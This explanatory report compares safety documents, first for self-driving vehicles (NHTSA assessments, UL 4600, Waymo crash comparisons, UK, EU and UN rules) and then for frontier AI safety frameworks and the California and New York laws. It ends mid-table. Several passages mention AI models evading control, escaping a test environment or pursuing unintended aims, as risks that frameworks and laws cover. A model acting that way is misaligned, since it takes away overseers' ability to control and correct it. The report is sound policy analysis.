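NHTSA could have made the answers comparable by asking every company about the same scenario. For example, it could have asked where and how quickly each company's car would stop if the main computer failed at 40 miles per hour, and how often this had worked in tests. The companies could still have designed their fallback systems however they liked.

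### Marketing or public information?

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that Waymo's document "reads more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed safety assessment. Traffic Technology Today's comparison of the first three VSSAs gives this complaint some support. Waymo, Ford and GM were all planning robotaxis for mapped areas of cities, so their documents should have been relatively easy to compare. But Ford wrote at length about training its test drivers, and GM listed reducing congestion among its goals without explaining how its cars would do that.

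NHTSA wanted VSSAs to inform the public, build trust and show that companies were thinking about safety, without making companies reveal their technology. A readable brochure can do all of that, and NHTSA never intended VSSAs to be safety cases. But a company trying to build trust has little reason to publish its failed tests.

NHTSA reports that states review a company's VSSA before issuing a permit, if they require one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wants NHTSA to make VSSAs compulsory and to evaluate them. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told NHTSA that simply renewing the programme was "insufficient". NHTSA replied that the guidance was voluntary and that changing it was outside the scope of the renewal.

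### UL 4600

Developers who want more structure can use UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Its main author was Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of people near the car.

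The standard sorts the items on its lists into four grades. A company must address every "mandatory" item, and can leave out a "required" one only if it does not apply to the vehicle. It can skip a "highly recommended" item if it records a reason, and a "recommended" one without giving a reason. The lists include both hazards and common mistakes in safety arguments, and a company may find a hazard there that it had never considered.

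UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, and measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case had stopped being true. Suppose a company claims that its car gives cyclists enough room, based on tests in which the car almost always passed them at a safe distance. The company would have to keep measuring that distance on the road. If the car began passing too closely, the company would have to re-examine the claim, even if no one had been hurt.

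UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk, a number of test miles or a road test that every car must pass. NHTSA (2020) listed it under "process measures", which concern how a company finds and reduces risks, separately from engineering measures such as performance thresholds. The standard makes a safety case easier to audit, but two companies could both follow it while accepting different levels of risk, so it does not provide a way to rank them.

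### How Waymo and Aurora structure their safety cases

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle is safe when everything works normally.
- It is safe when parts of it fail.
- The company finds and fixes safety problems as they emerge.
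- The vehicle can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

Much of this structure came from Uber's self-driving unit, which Aurora had bought. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that companies had until then been reluctant to share their safety cases or even reveal their format.

In 2023, Waymo published an account of its approach to safety. The company aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" and divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the hardware and software, behavioural hazards from how the car drives, and operational hazards from running the service, such as a passenger opening a door into traffic.

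The two structures partly match. Aurora's claim about failures largely overlaps with Waymo's architectural hazards, and its claim about normal driving corresponds to Waymo's behavioural hazards. A reader could use one company's structure to look for gaps in the other's. But "acceptably safe" and "absence of unreasonable risk" could mean different levels of risk, and most of the evidence is private. Outsiders can therefore compare how the two companies organise their arguments, but not how strong the arguments are.

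### American regulators turn to tests

In 2020, NHTSA thought it might be too early to write a performance standard for automated driving. It warned that a standard based on the wrong measure could miss important dangers, hold back better technology and give people an unreliable sense of security.

NHTSA has since changed course. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency began work on performance requirements, which by law it must state in objective terms. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", or things a self-driving car must be able to do, and tests for them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies and hopes to finish the work before President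 Trump's term ends.

*The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that in September 2026 NHTSA was still drafting its first formal request for comments on the standard. The agency was also preparing voluntary guidance to replace the 2017 document. The new guidance should cover remote operation, software updates and dealing with emergency services.

American law makes it hard to rely on safety cases because manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. A manufacturer can certify that its car stopped within 30 metres in a test, but it has no equally objective way to certify that the argument in its safety case is convincing.

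Fixed tests would be easier to compare than VSSAs, but they would have to be varied enough to catch real problems. The 2017 guidance expected cars to handle "temporary work zones". In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some had driven through construction zones at speed. A single test with one arrangement of cones might not have caught this problem, because real construction zones vary widely.

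The states control licensing, registration and traffic law, and the federal strategy of September 2026 does not change those powers. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. Authorisation relies largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails.

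### Britain, the EU and the UN

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles and to authorise vehicles as self-driving. The principles must aim for safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". A company that withholds safety information or falsifies it can be prosecuted. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

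The British standard of a careful and competent driver is hard to measure because crash statistics also include drunk, tired and reckless drivers. If careful and competent drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, a self-driving car that crashed 20% less often than average would fall well short of the standard. The regulator and the company would need to agree on an estimated crash rate for careful and competent drivers before they could tell whether a car met it.

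The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. They combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, an assessment of its safety concept, tests, and reporting after the vehicle goes into service. They suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as an acceptable risk, but a manufacturer can use another measure if it can justify the choice. A fleet averaging 25 miles per hour would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the suggested figure, so a manufacturer seeking approval for a new model will have to rely on other evidence.

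The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, and the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favour. One version is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and the other is for countries such as the United States that write the rules into their own law. Voting for the second version commits a country to consider adopting it, but not to adopt it.

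Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the main requirements in the draft. Manufacturers must have a safety management system that is open to audit, submit a safety case, show that their simulations and other tests are credible, and report serious incidents after release. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts relied more on these measures than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

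Authorities in different countries could judge the same safety case differently, as happened with European rail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence to provide. The guidance is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules more consistently.

The UN and American approaches may be hard to combine. A manufacturer could pass every American test and still have to persuade a European authority that the tests covered the right hazards. But a UN safety case could use the American test results as evidence, and regulators could compare those results more easily than the rest of the case.

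### Crash reports without mileage

Regulators can also compare what happens on the road. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. Between June and December 2025 it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems.

The reports do not include the distance each company's cars drove, so a regulator cannot use them to calculate crash rates like those of firms A and B in the earlier example.

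California used to collect more data, because companies had to report their mileage and their "disengagements" (the occasions when a safety driver took over) during testing. They stopped reporting both once they reached the deployment stage, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). The loss of the mileage figures mattered more, because disengagements were a poor basis for comparison. A company that told its drivers to take over early would look worse than one that told them to wait.

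NHTSA's crash counts are also hard to compare over time. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that had seldom needed follow-up, and stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, so a fall in reports after that date might come from the new rules. But NHTSA collects the reports to find defects, and they seem to work for that purpose. By July 2026, its contacts with companies about crashes reported under the new rules had helped lead to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

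### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates. In 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four American cities with estimates for human drivers in the same places. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's later updates cover many more miles and still show roughly 80% fewer injury crashes overall. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large over so many miles, so the main question is whether Waymo chose a fair estimate for human drivers.

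That estimate depends on several choices. Suppose a self-driving fleet drives only on city streets and has one injury crash per million miles. The table compares the fleet with human drivers as an analyst adjusts the human crash rate one step at a time. The rates are invented, but the share of unreported crashes is NHTSA's estimate.

| Human figure | Injury crashes per million miles | The fleet's rate is |
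|---|---|---|
| Police reports from all roads | 0.5 | Twice as high |
| City streets only | 1.0 | The same |
| Count every vehicle in a crash | 1.8 | 44% lower |
| Add the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about | 2.6 | 62% lower |

The first adjustment is fair because city streets have more junctions and pedestrians than motorways. The second is needed because police record one crash when two human drivers collide, even though both drivers were in it. A self-driving fleet counts every crash involving any of its cars, so the human figure should count each vehicle too. The last adjustment allows for crashes that companies must report but human drivers might not.

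Waymo's researchers make all three kinds of adjustment. Each is reasonable, but in this example they turn a fleet that looks twice as dangerous as human drivers into one that looks much safer. A regulator comparing two companies would need both to make the same adjustments.

Waymo has also worked with the insurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. These were liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes that other drivers caused. Still, Waymo did better on two different measures, so its result is less likely to come from a convenient definition of a crash.

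Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would be expected to have only two or three deaths in 200 million miles. A low overall injury rate also does not show that the cars handle every situation safely. Claims Journal reports that Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

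No one can make the same comparison for a company that keeps its mileage private. When NHTSA renewed the VSSA programme, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, suggested that every VSSA should state how and where the company would publish its crashes and mileage, so that independent researchers could check its safety claims. NHTSA thanked the institute but did not change the twelve elements.

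## What can be compared in frontier AI companies' safety documents

Outsiders mostly have to compare what AI companies have written, starting with their frontier safety frameworks. They can't calculate an accident rate for a frontier model because AI developers have no standard unit of use, and the catastrophes they most want to prevent have not happened. Waymo's crash rate, by contrast, is its crashes divided by the miles its cars have driven.

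METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to each publish a framework, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### The parts most frameworks share

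Most frameworks are sets of if-then rules. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, sets a capability threshold for it, and tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards against misuse and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If it can't do this well enough, it stops releasing or developing the model.

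| Part of the framework | Number of the 12 frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
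| A way to update the framework | 12 |

Six frameworks contain all nine parts: those of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

Two companies can include the same part in their safety documents and mean different things by it. NVIDIA has conditions for halting development, and the South Korean company Naver has conditions for halting deployment. METR lists neither company as having capability thresholds, so something else must trigger each halt.

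Frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's covers five areas, including manipulation and models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Only six of the twelve name the automation of AI research, so a regulator worried about that risk would find little to compare in the other six.

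### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for biological weapons, so these thresholds should be among the easiest to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but the company was rewriting it in August 2026 after its Astra model neared the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For Google DeepMind, the table uses version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quoted in December 2025.

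The table covers the threshold at which each company first requires stronger safeguards. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gets from using the model.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Anthropic and OpenAI, closely |
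| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Known chemical and biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Partly |
| Task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create it | Develop, prepare or carry out an attack | No |
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance | Uplift that adds expected harm | No, and none gives a number |
| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, roughly |
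| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe scale" | No |

Both Anthropic and OpenAI would count a biology graduate as a relevant user, whereas Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources. A virology professor with no money is poorly resourced but not a novice, so a model that helped only such people could cross Google DeepMind's threshold without crossing either of the others in the table. A model that helped a graduate make a weapon but not use it could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

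Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if a model connected to laboratory equipment can do all the work without a human. Anthropic's applies if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic explains this higher threshold in unusual detail. It describes a team that might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top programmes, and there are perhaps a few hundred such specialists in the world. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This definition would be much more useful to a tester than "significantly help".

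A new model's measured effect can depend heavily on what the tester compares it with. Suppose 20% of teams can complete a test task with the tools of 2021, 30% with the best AI models of 2023 and 40% with a new model. The new model doubles the success rate relative to the 2021 tools but raises it by only a third relative to the 2023 models.

Even the names of the levels are misleading. Microsoft rates a model's risk "critical" if the model significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making and delivering a known weapon, while OpenAI would rate the same ability "High". The two groups that studied the hydrogen filling station had the same problem with the red and green zones of their risk matrices.

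### How much uplift is significant?

A company could measure uplift directly by giving one group of volunteers the model and another only ordinary tools, then comparing how many in each group complete a harmless task that needs similar skills. Anthropic ran trials of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, reports that none of them had run such a trial on the flagship model that the index examined.

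A trial would not settle what counts as "significant". Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 8 of another 20 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost 50 percentage points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the plausible range would be a rise of about 11 to 29 points.

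A company that treated a model as dangerous only if a trial proved uplift would be more likely to clear the model if it ran a small trial. To make results comparable, companies would have to agree on the task, the size of the groups, how large an increase counts, and what to do when a result is uncertain.

### Thresholds that do have numbers

The thresholds for automated AI research are easier to compare. OpenAI sets one at a model that lets it make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic sets one at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if AI's own contribution could plausibly explain much of the increase. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to research.

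Suppose a generation took ten months in 2024, and nobody had sustained a faster pace without AI's help. OpenAI's threshold would then be a new generation every two months, and Anthropic's about every five. A developer that produced one every four months could cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Anthropic would also reach its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

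Some definitions of harm also include numbers. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's figure for economic damage is at least a hundred times xAI's. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

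Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, giving existential threats as one example, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for risks as Californian and EU law define them. A reader comparing the two companies on "catastrophic risk" therefore has to check which document each use of the term comes from.

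### Twelve frameworks against one checklist

Because the wording differs so much, comparing whole frameworks requires a common set of questions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

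One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, even if only in words. A framework that does not mention the subject gets 0%, one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

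The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally towards the overall score.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
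| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows a hypothetical company that matches the best existing framework on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

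Some of the best practices come from companies near the bottom of the table. Naver scores 90% for testing frequency because it promises to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Cohere, which comes last overall, has the clearest process for deciding which risks matter most. Amazon scores 74% for its measures against theft, which fill nearly three pages. xAI scores worst for treating risks but is the only company to set out the steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, so that it knows where to intervene.

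This is good evidence that letting companies write their own frameworks produces useful variety. It also supports the earlier point that the variety doesn't help much unless someone reads all the documents side by side. A developer that looked only at the market leaders would miss Naver's timetable and Amazon's security measures.

The composite is probably a little too high, though, because taking the highest of twelve scores also favors scores that were too generous by mistake. Suppose every company deserved 25% on some criterion, but each had a one in ten chance of wrongly being given 50%. The composite would then be 50% about 72% of the time.

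Companies also couldn't improve by copying each other in areas where all of them do poorly. No framework scores above 10% on looking for unknown kinds of risk, on stating an acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, or on setting measurable targets for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. All twelve frameworks score zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

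### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues judge only what companies have written. A careful company will therefore get a low score if it publishes little, and a company can get a high score even if it breaks its promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, for example, but released Grok 4 without a model card, where it would normally report them.

The scores also measure whether a framework includes a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company can get credit for a precise threshold that is far too high. The scoring excludes model cards and research papers because they vary so much, even between models from the same company, that they would have been hard to score consistently.

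The scores also depend on judgement. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. But the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores are public, so a reader who disagrees can change a score and see what difference it makes.

The ranking also depends on the equal weights. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. The authors disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

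Anthropic's top score is for a version of its policy it replaced in February 2026. It published five new versions between February and July that year, and the May version revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies that help outsiders track the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some other changes had weakened companies' commitments without a clear justification.

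### Whether the graders agree

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of seven experts grade companies for its index. The panel grades each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and looks at tests, real-world harms, research, whistleblowing and openness as well as frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition uses evidence collected up to 3 June.

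Five companies appear in both assessments and have published frameworks.

| Company | SaferAI score for the framework | Institute's grade for the framework | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings of frameworks are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, and SaferAI scored those two only one point apart. Two random rankings of five companies would agree this closely about 4% of the time. But the two assessments are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute's panel did its own grading, though, and could consider newer versions of the frameworks.

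A third assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say Meta does better in their study because its framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language. The other assessments also give credit for things like safety research. Because the assessments measure different things, a regulator would first have to decide which of those things it cared about.

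The graders disagree more about how good the frameworks are than about which are better. Anthropic, for example, received a B- from one grader and 34%, which sounds like a clear failure, from another. The teams in ASSURANCE and the banks with their own risk models showed a similar pattern.

Readers also can't easily tell how much the institute's seven experts agreed, because the institute publishes only their average grades. The experts could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a framework but still got a D- for frameworks, one step below xAI, which has published one. The panel gave the two Chinese companies some credit for having safety teams and signing general safety commitments.

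### Risk measured against rivals

Some frameworks let a company adjust its standards in response to what competitors do. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta promises to stop development only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the threats it has identified.

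Suppose a certain kind of attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI. Company A releases a model without safeguards, and the success rate rises to 10%. Company B has an equally capable model. Releasing it without safeguards would add nine percentage points compared with a world without AI. But attackers already have A's model, so B can argue that its own adds almost no risk, and drop its safeguards. A can then make the same argument by pointing to B's model. Each company can truthfully claim that it adds almost no risk, although attacks are ten times as likely to succeed as they were without AI.

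These clauses also make two companies' claims hard to compare. If one company measures its model's risk against a world without AI and another measures it against whatever its rivals have released, their figures mean different things. The second company's figure can change when a rival releases a new model.

In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

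That is a serious argument against a company pausing alone, but it doesn't justify reporting only relative risk. If companies published both relative and absolute risk, a regulator could see how much danger the industry as a whole was creating. Anthropic has partly accepted this. Its policy now requires Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models, and the company aims to have independent outsiders review them.

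The institute's reviewers were less sympathetic, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks throughout the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. METR's counts of halting conditions are from December 2025, so they may now overstate how firmly companies are committed to stopping.

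### Choices hidden inside a test score

Two companies with identical thresholds could still get different results from the same test. Martino Lena pointed out that OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, and this choice can also affect which of two models looks more dangerous.

Suppose two models each get 100 dangerous tasks. Model X completes 30, fails 60 and refuses 10. Model Y completes 20, fails 40 and refuses 40.

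| How the tester treats refusals | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | 40% | 60% |
| As failures | 30% | 20% |
| Leaves them out | 33% | 33% |

Under OpenAI's rule, Y looks much more capable. Under the opposite rule, X does, and if the tester leaves refusals out, they tie. If someone bypassed the models' refusals, X could complete between 30 and 40 of the tasks and Y between 20 and 60, so the results cannot show which model is more capable.

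OpenAI's rule is a cautious way to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but it works poorly for ranking companies because a developer that trains its model to refuse more often gets a worse score. Companies could avoid this problem by publishing all three counts. They could also test a version of the model not trained to refuse, as some leading developers do.

Reported scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. A model that completes a task one time in five will complete it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent. One company could therefore report 20% and another 89% for equally capable models.

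Companies also differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's abilities, for example by giving it better tools or more time. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for explaining how it does this and five other companies zero. A model's low score on a dangerous task may mean the model is weak or the testers did not try hard.

### From thresholds to safety cases

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to put more weight on arguments. Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe, but leaves the method open. It admits this is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. Its preferred solution is to have third parties decide which developers must submit arguments and which arguments are adequate, which is close to how HSE treats offshore operators.

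In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, making it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate incidents of model misbehavior.

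Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added safety cases to the company's process. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

It is unclear whether outsiders will be able to read these safety cases. Even if they can't, writing them may help OpenAI understand its own models, which Barrell thought was the main purpose of an offshore safety case. But outsiders could not check the reasoning as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's reviewers might notice a missing definition, but the public would have to trust that they had.

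Publishing safety cases would not be enough to make them comparable. A safety case for a training run has to address what a model might do before anyone outside the company uses it, such as escaping from its test environment, while one for a released model also has to address millions of users, some of them malicious. If OpenAI published the first kind and a rival published the second, the two documents would cover different hazards in different settings. OpenAI is still writing the framework for its safety cases, so this would be a good time for developers to agree on which stages to cover and how to define harm at each one.

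### Attempts at common reporting

Some groups have tried asking every company the same questions. The Future of Life Institute surveyed the nine companies in its index on topics such as outside testing and the internal use of models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began. The G7 countries also have a voluntary reporting scheme, and in September 2025 the OECD published a comparison of what companies had submitted. Companies can decline to take part in either the survey or the scheme, though some governments now require large developers to publish a framework.

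The institute's survey also covers each outside evaluator's ties to the company, including financial ones. This matters for comparing test results because "independent testing" can mean testing by anyone from a paid contractor to a group free to publish whatever it finds. The institute's reviewers concluded that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

OpenAI says it will work with other leading developers on industry standards and argue for countries to measure capabilities in compatible ways. It also supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

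Under a more specific proposal from OpenAI, developers would agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. It suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a limit, and has published how its own models' scores have changed.

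Perplexity is a number, but comparing it across models also requires common rules. A model reads text in pieces called tokens, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely options for each token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150. If the first has a perplexity of 10 per token, the second has a perplexity of about 4.6 and looks about twice as good. For a fair comparison, developers would have to use the same text and a unit that does not depend on the model, such as characters.

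Perplexity measures a model's general ability, not how dangerous it is. Two models with the same perplexity could differ a lot in how much information they can give about making weapons, if one developer had removed that material from the training data. Developers would still need to agree on tests for each kind of harm.

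## What frontier AI law fixes and what it leaves to the developer

Legislators have begun to set some of the common rules that AI developers have not agreed on themselves. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, under an amendment the governor signed in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, but its main duties start only in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Of these four laws, only California's and the EU's bind frontier developers in December 2026.

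### Ten topics and one definition of catastrophe

SB 53 places its strictest requirements on companies that have revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework that covers ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same ten topics and the same definition of catastrophic risk. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before final passage.

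| Subject | What the state laws fix | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | How likely the harm must be to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk |
| Cause | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without human oversight, or a model evading control | Which ways of causing the harm to study |
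| Capability thresholds | The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses them | Where they lie, and which tests to use |
| Safeguards | The framework must describe how the developer applies them | Which ones, and how well they must work |
| Outside evaluators | A report on each new model must summarise how far they were involved | Who they are and what they can see |
| Changes to the framework | A yearly review, and publication of any material change within 30 days, with a justification | What to change, and whether to weaken it |
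| Incidents | Which incidents to report, and the deadline | How to investigate them |

The state laws' common definition of harm is useful. xAI and OpenAI would classify an attack that killed 500 people differently under their own frameworks, but it would meet the legal definition for both.

The definition also partly stops companies from measuring their risk against rivals. It excludes information only if people can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't dismiss the risk from a weapon recipe by saying that a rival's chatbot already supplies it. But the laws do not stop a developer from writing a framework that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival does.

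The laws also set no probability above which a risk counts as material. If two developers each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their model will contribute to a catastrophe, one could call that risk material and the other could call it immaterial.

California's legislators found that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". They mostly standardised the headings, as NHTSA did for self-driving cars. Unlike self-driving car developers, AI developers have to publish what they write. Of the nine elements suggested earlier for every safety case, the state laws at least partly cover the system, the harm, outside checks and incidents. They do not require developers to state how confident they are, what they have assumed, or which evidence counts against their claims.

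### Who receives the documents

An offshore operator cannot start production until HSE accepts its safety case, but none of the four AI laws gives anyone the role of accepting a developer's framework.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
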